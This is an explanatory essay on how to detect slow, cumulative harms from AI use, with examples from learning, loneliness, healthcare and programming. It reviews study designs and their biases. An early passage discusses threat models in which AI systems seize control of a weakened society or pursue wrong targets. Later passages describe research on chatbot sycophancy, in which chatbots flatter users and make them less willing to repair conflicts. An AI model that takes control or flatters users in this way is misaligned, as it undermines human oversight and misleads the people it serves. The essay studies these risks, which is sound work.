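The step most open to doubt is the one from a terrible crisis to an unrecoverable one. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But help also travels through those connections, and Covid-19 did not cause a collapse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that the theory still depends heavily on people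 such as cyberattackers. An attack on three continents' power grids is also much larger than the modest shock that is supposed to be enough to cause collapse once society has become fragile.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will do several kinds of harm, the harms will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum, and the total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The second claim relies mainly on the idea that some harms make society worse at dealing with others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state, and rich people who can buy protection have less reason to fix the problem. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. Emergencies also use up staff and money, as Covid-19 did in Britain, so a country busy with cyberattacks might respond poorly to a new disease.

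Bales calls the third claim speculative and describes three ways it could come true. A few people, companies or states could gain almost all power, societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that pursue the wrong targets, or AI systems could seize control of a society too weak to stop them. The first fits awkwardly with the mechanism behind the second claim, because it requires very strong states or companies and that mechanism weakens states. Bales answers that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that a weak state could fall to a coup and then become strong. Both are possible, but each adds a condition that must be met for the first scenario to happen. Bales also sets aside AI's benefits and any interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. The model therefore describes how things could go badly wrong but doesn't estimate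 how likely that is.

The theory of gradual disempowerment describes how people could lose influence without anything breaking down. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. About 60% of US GDP goes to pay for labour, most governments depend on taxes from their citizens, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, companies and states lose this reason to look after people. They compare such states to ones funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens. Companies with large AI profits can also lobby for rules that let them replace more people, so people who lose economic influence lose political influence too. In the end, people may have no meaningful say over resources, and some may be unable to meet their basic needs.

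*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of this as a flowchart, from capable AI through widespread use and lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. That version requires wages to disappear with nothing to replace them. Bales points out that AI might create new kinds of work, and governments could share out the profits. Kulveit and colleagues reply that sharing the profits would only replace one problem with another, since people would then depend on payments from a state that no longer needs their taxes.

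The claim in the theory that most needs support is that people won't use their influence while they still have it. Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out resistance. English textile workers, for example, smashed power looms in 1811–12, and American screenwriters have gone on strike to demand rules on AI. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting direct effect, but expects today's threatened workers to organise better because many are highly skilled.

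Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with AI-powered police could suppress protest, and that countries that hold back from AI will fall behind. But a state can't safely ignore protest until it has replaced the people who staff its police and army. Much of the disempowerment would already have happened by then, so the theory still has to explain why people didn't stop it earlier. Jedlička expects countries with different laws and welfare systems to take different paths, which would make a worldwide and permanent loss of influence less likely.

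### What could hold the effects back

People can learn when to distrust AI, as Shaw and Nave's participants did when they earned money for correct answers and found out immediately whether they were right. A programmer whose code crashes should therefore learn this more easily than someone who never finds out that AI gave her bad advice about her sister.

Institutions can change the conditions in which people use AI. A school can move essays into the classroom, and a hospital can require doctors to do some procedures without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. The crash was immediately obvious, but institutions may correct a harm that builds up slowly only after somebody has measured it.

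Better models make fewer errors, which weakens the loop at a different point. If a model makes half as many mistakes and people check it as carefully as before, half as many get into the records. But people may check less carefully once mistakes become rare, which could undo some of the gain. Accuracy alone doesn't prevent flattery, because a chatbot can encourage someone's grudge without stating anything false. In the theory of gradual disempowerment, better models make the problem worse, because institutions need people less as AI becomes able to do more.

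Slow adoption gives all these corrections more time to work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned whole factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. Narayanan and Kapoor regard harms such as inequality and the erosion of trust as extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

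They cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Their argument that adoption is slow applies better to hospitals than to homework, because a teenager doesn't need a regulator's approval or a redesigned factory to start using a chatbot. Most students in the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied took up AI within three years. Slow adoption is therefore a stronger reply to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues than to worries about learning. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start doesn't show that the impact will stay gradual.

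Correction can also do damage. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. Groups that profit from AI could come into serious conflict with groups that have lost their work to it. Such resistance might stop gradual disempowerment while doing serious damage to society.

### How to tell if compounding is winning

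More harm from more use is not enough to show compounding, because simple addition would produce the same result. The harm would have to keep growing, by larger and larger steps, while the amount of use stayed the same. Imagine a hospital that gives AI the same number of tasks every year:

| Year | Errors the AI makes | Share that staff catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
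| 2 | 800 | 85% | 120 |
| 3 | 640 | 75% | 160 |

The AI improves every year, yet more errors get through, and the second increase is larger than the first. This may simply be because better models make subtler mistakes, which would have fooled the staff in year 1 too. The hospital could check by planting the same set of old errors every year. If staff caught fewer of those, they would have become worse at checking. If the departments where checking had declined most then handed more of their work to AI, weaker checking and greater reliance on AI would be reinforcing each other. And if the number of missed errors kept rising after the hospital had brought in extra training and second checks, the problem would be compounding faster than the hospital was correcting it.

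The best long-term data so far show a different pattern. In the Chinese county, the loss in monthly exam scores levelled off and later shrank.

For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complex laws have become. Kasirzadeh wants early-warning signals of the point at which corrections can no longer contain a crisis, but leaves open how to identify them. A fall in labour's share would not by itself show that people had lost control, since they might own shares in AI companies or vote for higher benefits. Failed attempts at correction would be better evidence. The theory of gradual disempowerment would have strong support if voters in many countries repeatedly chose governments that promised to limit AI in some area, and the limits failed more often as those countries came to depend on AI. Countries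 that depended heavily on AI and still made such limits work would count against it.

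## Why slow effects are hard to measure

A hospital can plant the same errors every year and see whether its staff catch fewer of them. Nobody has a comparable record for most people who use AI, so studies of them can miss a real harm or find one that isn't there.

Parikh and colleagues outline a study that would face many of the obstacles to measuring slow effects. It would follow teenagers aged 13 to 17 with no history of depression, record their chatbot use for a year, and count how many became depressed. But teenagers who are prone to depression may turn to chatbots for support. Time with a chatbot may also replace time with friends, and the chatbot will probably change during the year.

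### Short experiments and changing products

In a typical experiment, people use AI for one task and researchers measure the result soon afterwards. Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying diet by measuring a single meal in a laboratory. Researchers can see what sugar does to the blood within an hour, but not what ten years of sugary meals do to the heart. The effect of programming with AI for years depends on carry-over and latency, so a quiz taken straight after one session can't measure it.

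AI use also varies in kind, as diets do. Parikh and colleagues propose recording each person's access to AI, which systems they use, how much they use them, for what purpose, and how far they depend on them. Suppose two students each spend an hour a day with a chatbot, one asking for explanations and the other for finished homework. A study that recorded only time spent would average a likely benefit with a likely harm.

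Researchers also have to decide what part AI plays in the chain of causes. Parikh and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

- AI is the exposure if a companion chatbot affects a teenager's mood.
- It is a confounder, meaning a hidden common cause, if an algorithm affects both how long she spends on social media and how she feels.
- It is a mediator, or a step between cause and effect, if richer families are healthier partly because they can pay for better AI tools.
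- It is an effect modifier if it changes the strength of some other cause, for example by making a doctor's inexperience matter less.

A researcher should adjust for a confounder, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect she is trying to measure. The dispute over the Chinese school data was about whether to adjust for study time, since AI seems to have lowered exam scores partly by reducing how long students studied.

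Longer studies are difficult because the product changes while they run. According to the University of Cambridge, the psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias argue that research on digital products can be out of date before it is finished, because companies change them daily or weekly. If users relied on a chatbot more in the second year of a study than in the first, the effects of earlier use might have accumulated, or the company might have released a more agreeable version. Chatbots also adapt to each user, so two people who use the same one on the same day may get quite different responses. Old studies can still be informative about things that depend mainly on people, such as how fast they forget a skill, but are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes.

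Long trials have practical difficulties too. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that participants drop out, that trials typically last only weeks, and that people behave differently when they know researchers are logging their conversations. A participant might not ask a chatbot about her marriage, for example. If she grew lonelier over the year, the cause might be a divorce rather than the chatbot. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* points out that tracing such a change to a particular behaviour of the model is harder still.

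Some researchers instead use language models to simulate users, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that long simulations drift into unrealistic situations and can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data. Li and colleagues point out that a simulated user's dependence on a chatbot is not evidence that a real person would become dependent.

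### Who chooses to use AI

People choose how much to use AI, and this alone can produce a large difference between heavy and light users. Suppose 100 weak students average 50 on an exam and 100 strong students average 70. AI has no effect on any of them, but 80 of the weak students and 20 of the strong ones are heavy users. If each group's heavy and light users score the same on average, heavy users will average 54 and light users 66.

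| Group | Weak students (average 50) | Strong students (average 70) | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 80 | 20 | 54 |
| Light users | 20 | 80 | 66 |

Heavy users score 12 points lower than light users because more of them were weak to begin with. If AI raised every heavy user's score by 5 points, they would still be 7 points behind. Self-selection can also hide harm. If the heavy users were instead 80 of the strong students and 20 of the weak ones, and AI lowered each of their scores by 5 points, they would still score 7 points higher than light users.

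Comparing weak students only with other weak students would remove the false gap, but only if the researchers knew who was weak. Suppose they rely on an earlier test that misplaces one in five students, among heavy and light AI users alike. Among the students labelled weak, heavy users average 51 and light users 60, because the light users include many strong students whom the test misplaced. The gap among those labelled strong is the same size, so adjusting for ability removes only about 3 of the 12 points. Even if the test misplaced only one student in ten, a gap of nearly 6 points would remain.

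Strömberg and colleagues avoided much of the self-selection problem by comparing changes in the same students' marks, which cancelled out lasting differences between students. Fang and colleagues couldn't tell from their trial whether heavier chatbot use made people worse off, because participants chose how much they used the chatbot.

Workplace studies can have the opposite bias. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, acknowledges that people interested in such tools were probably more likely to take part. The study also began too early to show whether users were losing skills.

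AI companies have far larger data sets, but these cover only their own users. Harvard Gazette (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 1 million ChatGPT messages, in which the share of messages that were personal rose from about half to nearly three-quarters in the year to June 2025. Such records show what people ask, but Parikh and colleagues say that using them to study health effects is like studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. The records also don't cover people after they stop using the product. If some people gave up ChatGPT because they felt it was making them worse writers, the remaining users would look better off than the whole group who had tried it.

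Random assignment deals with self-selection if people accept the condition they are given. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI can do, found that getting people to accept it was becoming a problem among experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed their tasks in advance, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second round began that August with 57 programmers. The ten who had returned from the first round took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

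METR considers the second set of results unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks these problems made AI look less useful than it was.

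A trial that asked people to give up AI for three months might similarly lose those who rely on it most. If their skills had also declined most, the trial would understate the harm. But reluctance to give up AI is not evidence of harm, since most people would also be reluctant to give up other useful things, such as their washing machines.

### When everyone is exposed

Comparisons between users and non-users can also fail because one person's use of AI affects others. Parikh and colleagues point out that standard methods assume this doesn't happen. Suppose half of a class uses AI for homework. The users' exam scores fall by 6 points, and everyone else's fall by 4 because class discussions get worse. Comparing the two halves would show a loss of only 2 points, although the class lost 5 on average. If the teacher instead gave a fixed number of top grades, non-users would gain whenever users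 did worse, and the comparison would exaggerate the harm to the class.

In the extreme case, everyone is exposed and there is nobody to compare them with. Rose (1985) argued in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that researchers can't identify a universal exposure as a cause by comparing individuals within the population. They will find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people who got lung cancer with people who didn't would conclude that it was a genetic disease.

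Similarly, if every student used AI for homework and learned less as a result, the least conscientious might lose the most. A study of those students would correctly find that conscientiousness predicted exam scores, but it would not show why the average had fallen.

Rose's solution was to compare populations or to follow one population as its exposure changes. In Scotland, where all the tap water was soft, researchers saw no relation between the softness of the water and local death rates from heart disease, but they found one when they looked at the whole of the United Kingdom. Such comparisons have a weakness, which Marmot explains in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, a commentary on Rose's paper. A pattern across populations may not hold for the individuals in them, and assuming that it does is known as the ecological fallacy. If reading scores fell fastest in the countries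 that used AI most, the fall might still be among children who didn't use it.

Some groups are already close to the situation Rose described. In the survey *Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students*, 238 of 249 students had used AI. Comparing them with the other 11 would give a margin of error of about 0.6 standard deviations, larger than most effects found in chatbot trials. Researchers could still compare frequent and infrequent users, because half of the students used AI daily and about a fifth used it once a week at most.

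Rose's argument therefore applies only partly to personal exposure. It applies more strongly to ambient exposure, because anyone who reads the web is likely to come across AI-written text, and people who avoid the web differ from everyone else in many other ways.

### What AI use replaces

A study needs a counterfactual as well as a comparison group. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin argues that whether a chatbot does harm or good can depend on what its users would otherwise have done. He gives the example of Cheng and colleagues' research on sycophancy, which found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and that sycophantic replies made users less willing to repair a conflict.

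The people in that comparison were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. In one of the experiments, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. But someone who has quarrelled with her sister would usually talk to her husband or a friend, who might take her side even more readily than a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that a more sycophantic chatbot has worse effects than a less sycophantic one, but not that people who consult a sycophantic chatbot end up worse off than they would without one.

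Tappin's loneliness example shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI model, chatting with a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The AI and the stranger reduced loneliness by about the same amount, and the other two activities didn't reduce it. The experiment didn't include time with friends or family, which might have reduced it more than either.

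Suppose an hour with a friend lowers loneliness by 8 points, an hour with a chatbot lowers it by 5, and an hour alone has no effect. If seven in ten users would otherwise have been alone and three would have seen a friend, the chatbot leaves users 2.6 points less lonely on average than they would have been without it. If three would have been alone and seven would have seen a friend, the same chatbot leaves them 0.6 points lonelier.

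Tappin adds that widespread chatbot use can change the alternatives to it, because the friend you would have called may also be talking to a chatbot. A trial would then show that chatbots help each user, who would otherwise be alone, even if everyone was less lonely before chatbots existed.

The choice of counterfactual also matters in medicine and law. A therapy chatbot called Therabot improved people's symptoms over four weeks compared with a waiting list. Waiting may itself make people feel worse, so the trial could have exaggerated the benefit. The trial also can't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken. Tappin found no explanation in the law or its guidelines of how to establish what those people would have done otherwise.

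Measuring a slow effect means comparing how a person developed over time with how they would have developed otherwise. A student's writing score might rise from 50 to 58 over three years with a chatbot, when it would have risen to 62 without one. Because she improved every year, neither she nor her teacher would be likely to notice the 4-point loss.

### Faulty reports and missing baselines

Many studies measure exposure by asking people how much they use AI, and the answers can be badly wrong. The University of Chicago describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI but estimated that about 90% of their peers did. Students may overestimate how much others use AI, but some probably also hide their own use.

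If the true figure were 90%, three-quarters of the students who said they didn't use AI would be users. Suppose AI lowered every user's score by 10 points. The self-declared non-users would then have lost 7.5 points on average, so the survey would show a difference of only 2.5 points between them and the self-declared users.

Records of web browsing avoid this problem. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* reports on a study of more than 14 million website visits, in which AI made up less than 1% of most people's online activity. But browsing histories leave out apps and don't show whether a student read the AI's answer or pasted it into her essay.

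People also misjudge how AI affects them. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the programmers in METR's first experiment believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Someone who can't tell how AI affected an afternoon's work is unlikely to know how several years of using it have affected her judgement, so her impression that it has made her sharper or duller is weak evidence.

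Even well-run surveys can be hard to compare over time. Pew Research Center (2026) previously asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, but changed the question in 2026. Part of any difference between the earlier and later figures could come from the change in wording.

Researchers can't go back and test people before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Few employers had measured how well their staff could write or check facts without help. Schools have earlier exam results, but the pandemic had disrupted teaching, so scores from 2021 or 2022 may be unusually low. If pupils were still catching up when they started using AI, their recovery could hide a loss caused by AI. Children who started school after 2022 have no scores from before ChatGPT. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health.

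What a test measures can also change. In 2020, a take-home essay was mainly a test of writing, but a student's mark now also depends on how well she uses AI. Moving the essay into the classroom keeps AI out, but a student who normally writes with AI may do badly partly because she isn't used to the format. METR had a similar problem measuring how long programmers spent on tasks. Programmers would start an AI agent on one task and work on another while they waited, so the hours they reported for each task became less meaningful. Some also used AI to produce more documentation or better code, which a measure of speed doesn't capture.

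### Harms that never become incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, but the ones that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues used record only single events, and one requires the event to be sudden. These databases are unlikely to capture a loss of critical thinking, which researchers can measure only over months or years.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with a broader definition that includes a "series of events", according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so slow harm could qualify. But somebody has to report the harm first, and newspapers are unlikely to report that a particular student writes slightly worse than she would have without AI.

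*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. In one, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after several months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such conversations can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. People know about this case because he died. If the conversations had only made him gradually more withdrawn, they would probably not be in any database.

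The databases also can't show how common a harm is, because they don't count the people who use AI without incident. If reports doubled while the number of users tripled, reports per user would have fallen by a third. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* suggests that the totals are a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many cases go unreported. For slow harm, that lower bound is close to zero, so the true total could be almost anything.

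### What social media research found

Researchers have faced most of these obstacles with social media, and after two decades they still disagree about how much harm it does. One reason is that the average effects seem small. According to the online magazine Future, Orben found that technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in adolescents' well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. That corresponds to a correlation of less than about 0.07, small enough to be one of the background correlations that Primbs and colleagues warn about.

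A cause that explains little of the variation between people can still be important. Marmot gives the example of a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, even though 95% of those deaths were among smokers. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes is a poor way to predict whether they will.

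The comparison with social media is imperfect because lung cancer is rare, whereas everyone has some level of well-being. A correlation of 0.07 is hard to reconcile with a large average effect, unless something else is masking it, but it is compatible with a large effect on a few people. If social media lowered well-being by half a standard deviation in one adolescent in ten, raised it by as much in another one in ten, and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be zero. The study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite found a similar mix of associations. But researchers who look for a harmed group after seeing the results will often find one by chance. If they test 20 groups at the usual 5% level and there is no effect in any of them, they should expect one false positive on average.

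Causation is even harder to establish. Some researchers blame smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. A correlation between social media use and loneliness would not show how much of the loneliness social media caused, because lonely teenagers may also go online more.

The long history of alarm about new media is another reason for caution. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941. She concluded that more than half of them were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared these children to alcoholics. Similar fears followed about comics, television, video games and social media.

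Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how technology affects people, so they start again with the same basic questions. Before they finish, the public begins to worry about a newer technology.

This history should make us more sceptical of claims that AI is addictive or is ruining a generation, since people made such claims about radio. But it doesn't show that the earlier fears were wrong. According to Orben, people generally stopped worrying because their attention had moved to a newer technology, not because research had reassured them. Chatbots also differ from radio in that they can write a child's homework.

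Orben also notes that skeptics of such alarms often hear that the true effects will become clear only with time. This may be correct, as it was for asbestos, but people can say it about any technology at any time. Anyone who predicts slow harm from AI should therefore say how large it will be and when it should be visible.

Waiting for firm evidence also has drawbacks. Orben cites the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's bad effects are obvious, society has usually adapted to it so thoroughly that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben and Matias add that technology companies use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation, while obstructing access to the data researchers need.

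### How much a result should change our minds

Li and colleagues write that the difficulty of detecting accumulative harm is not evidence that the harm is absent, though it isn't evidence of harm either. How much we learn from a study depends on how often it would find harm if the harm were real, and how often it would do so if there were none.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI causes a particular slow harm. A weak study, such as a short survey of people who chose how much to use AI, might find the harm 30% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. A strong study might find it 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. These figures are only illustrative, but they imply very different conclusions:

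| Result | Chance of harm after the weak study | Chance of harm after the strong study |
|---|---|---|
| Finds harm | 60% | 95% |
| Finds no harm | 47% | 10% |

The weak study barely changes the odds whatever it finds. Ten independent weak studies that all found no harm would lower the chance of harm to 21%. But if all ten relied on students to admit how much they used AI, they would share an error, and the last few would add very little evidence.

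## Studies that could detect cumulative harm

No study design avoids every obstacle to measuring slow effects, but results from designs with different weaknesses can corroborate one another. A randomised trial rules out self-selection but rarely lasts long. School records cover years, but the students in them choose for themselves whether to use AI.

### Randomised trials with several doses

In the most direct design, researchers randomly assign people to different amounts of AI use for several months and test them repeatedly without AI. They then take AI away from everybody and test again. The repeated tests show whether a gap between the groups grows over time, and testing after the withdrawal shows how much of the gap lasts.

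Several trials have done parts of this. Kirk and colleagues could set how strongly their chatbot sought a relationship with the user, so they used five doses. Before the trial, they checked with 297 people that each step up the scale changed the chatbot's behaviour by a similar amount, because uneven steps might have produced a curve in the results. They also used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no company could update it during the trial. But it was far smaller than the leading models.

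Firms can run larger and longer trials. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment on how a generative AI tool changed work patterns, in which half of 7,137 workers received the tool. To measure the tool's effect on skill, researchers would also have to test both groups without it.

Trials of learning are usually much shorter. Contractor and Reyes list one in which 452 programming students in Munich did a single 90-minute exercise, and another in which pupils at a Chinese high school got AI feedback on their physics homework for five weeks.

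The timing of the test matters as much as the length of the trial. In *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, Chen and Yu (2025) registered a trial of 600 people, half of whom are allowed to use a language model during a set of thinking tasks. The plan includes no later test without AI, so the trial can show how well people perform with help but not whether the help changes their abilities.

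Even a well-designed trial can't run for decades. It also reveals little about ambient exposure, because people in every group read the same web.

### Paying people to stop

Many potential participants already use AI, so taking it away can be easier than introducing it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, paid at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

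The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect was larger among people with older accounts but unrelated to how much time they spent with AI each day. An effect that built up over months could produce the link with account age, but people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

The trial did not test skill, and adding a test could reveal only reversible harm. If AI had permanently lowered everyone's skill, which is the case most like lead exposure, two weeks without it would change nothing and both groups would score the same.

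Uneven dropout can also bias the results. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey of the trial period, compared with 74% in the one-day group. Pay may partly explain the difference, since the bonus was $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. If the people who dropped out would have scored half a standard deviation lower on a skill test than those who stayed, the uneven dropout would create a false gap of about 0.06 standard deviations between the groups.

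People may not go back to their old habits after an experiment ends. The Hamilton Project (2026), an economic policy group at Brookings, describes an experiment in which people who were paid to spend less time on social media continued to do so after the payments ended. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the two-week group was still less lonely than the other group two weeks after the trial, by 0.16 standard deviations. But its members also reported using AI less, so some of the lasting benefit may have come from that lower use. Among the people who shared their usage records, the difference in use was not statistically significant.

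Smaller studies observe people more closely. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), ten South Korean workers kept diaries while going without language models for four days. They could quit at any time, because the researchers expected the restriction might cause stress at work. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study with four phases over about two weeks. People use AI normally, then face a block they can bypass, then a full block, and finally return to normal use. They also do thinking tasks in the laboratory, but people get better at such tasks with practice, and that improvement could be mistaken for recovery.

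### Staggered rollouts

Firms, school districts and hospital groups often introduce AI at some sites before others. Researchers can compare changes at sites that have it with changes over the same months at sites still waiting for it. If the organisation draws lots to decide the order, the rollout becomes a randomised trial at little extra cost.

*AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) is a registered study of a large technology firm that randomly gave some of its sales and support staff AI tools in 2024–25. One of the tools listens to calls and suggests what to say. The firm also randomly assigned customers, so that each customer spoke only to employees in one group. After several quarters it gave everyone the tools, so there is no comparison group for later effects.

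Even before that point, a careless comparison can hide the harm. Suppose AI lowers a school's average exam score by another 2 points each year, and School A gets it a year before School B. During School B's first year with AI, its score falls by 2 points. So does School A's, because the harm there is still growing. An analyst who used School A as the comparison would conclude that AI had no effect on School B. To avoid this, researchers should compare schools that have just started using AI only with schools that don't have it yet.

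There is less evidence from hospitals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians lose skill after using AI, the Polish study of colonoscopies. If the clinics had introduced the AI system in random order, researchers could have used the clinics still waiting for it to check whether detection rates were falling anyway.

A trial at a hospital in Larissa, Greece, will randomly assign colonoscopy trainees to learn with or without AI, then swap the groups. It should finish in July 2027, according to its record on the trial-tracking site Syfrah (2026). Trainees have less skill to lose than experts, so the trial mainly tests whether AI stops people from learning. Planned enrollment is only ten trainees, and a comparison of five with five can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations. Swapping the groups helps because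 each trainee can be compared with herself, but she keeps what she learned in the first period, so the two periods are not independent.

### Bans and outages

Italy banned ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why the ban is a good natural experiment, meaning an event that changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The regulator was worried about privacy, not the economy, and gave no warning. People who lost access had not chosen to and had no time to prepare.

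Even so, analyses of the ban's effect on programmers disagree. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days. Experienced programmers did slightly worse on routine tasks such as fixing bugs.

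*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4%. It argues that the earlier analysis was too short because it covered only four working days before the ban began and four after. The ban also didn't cut off all access to AI. GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant, still worked, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that more Italians began using software that hides a user's location. Both would make the effect of losing AI look smaller than it was.

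Bonabi and colleagues also report that programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% during the ban, and conclude that ChatGPT helps people acquire skills. It may, but programmers can also use ChatGPT to publish code in languages they don't know. To find out whether they had learned the languages, researchers would have to test them without assistance.

ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so a slow effect had had little time to build up. A month-long ban today would be more informative, particularly if students or professionals were due to take an exam before and after it. An outage of a few hours is too short to be a washout, but it can show how well people cope when AI suddenly becomes unavailable. Parikh and colleagues add that researchers could use new laws and changes to a chatbot's safety filters in the same way.

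### Following people who choose for themselves

In a cohort study, people agree to share records of their AI use and take a test without AI every few months. Researchers can then see whether a fall in skill came before or after a rise in use, which a single survey can't show. Parikh and colleagues note that nobody has yet set up such cohorts to study AI's effects on health.

Existing studies have some of the features needed to detect cumulative harm. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Rani and colleagues tested people on new items right after they had used AI and found that their accuracy declined over several weeks. The study followed no group without AI, so boredom might explain the decline. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used much larger records. It combined an automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations with three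 months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, a survey, and the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The trial measured outcomes such as loneliness and dependence but not skill.

Parikh and colleagues recommend two methods for drawing conclusions about cause from records like these. In one, target trial emulation, researchers first describe the randomised trial they would ideally run, including who could join, what each group would do and when follow-up would start. They then choose people from the records who fit that plan. For example, they might take accountants who had never used AI at work before January 2026, and compare those who started that month with those who didn't, following both groups from January. Comparing people who had used AI for two years with people who had never used it would leave out everyone who tried AI and gave it up.

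Marginal structural models help when AI use and skill affect each other. A programmer's skill in March may influence how much she uses AI in April, so researchers need to account for it. But her skill in March may already be lower because she used AI in February, and comparing people with equal skill in March would hide that harm.

The model solves this by giving people different weights. Suppose that in April 80 out of 100 weak programmers use AI and 20 don't. Each of the 80 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 20 counts as five, so each group counts as 100. The researchers do the same for strong programmers and repeat the process every month. Users and non-users then have the same mix of weak and strong programmers, and any harm from February still shows in the results.

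Neither method can correct for a difference that nobody has measured, such as ambition. Also, if every weak programmer uses AI, there are no weak programmers without it to give extra weight to.

### Monitoring whole populations

American paediatricians have compared children's height and weight with standard charts since 1977. A low reading prompts a doctor to look further, though it is not itself a diagnosis. Brookings proposes testing whether a similar check could work for thinking skills. Suitable tests may already exist, such as the NIH Toolbox, which has norms for people aged 7 to over 85. The ABCD Study already follows more than 10,000 American adolescents, and its organisers could add questions about AI.

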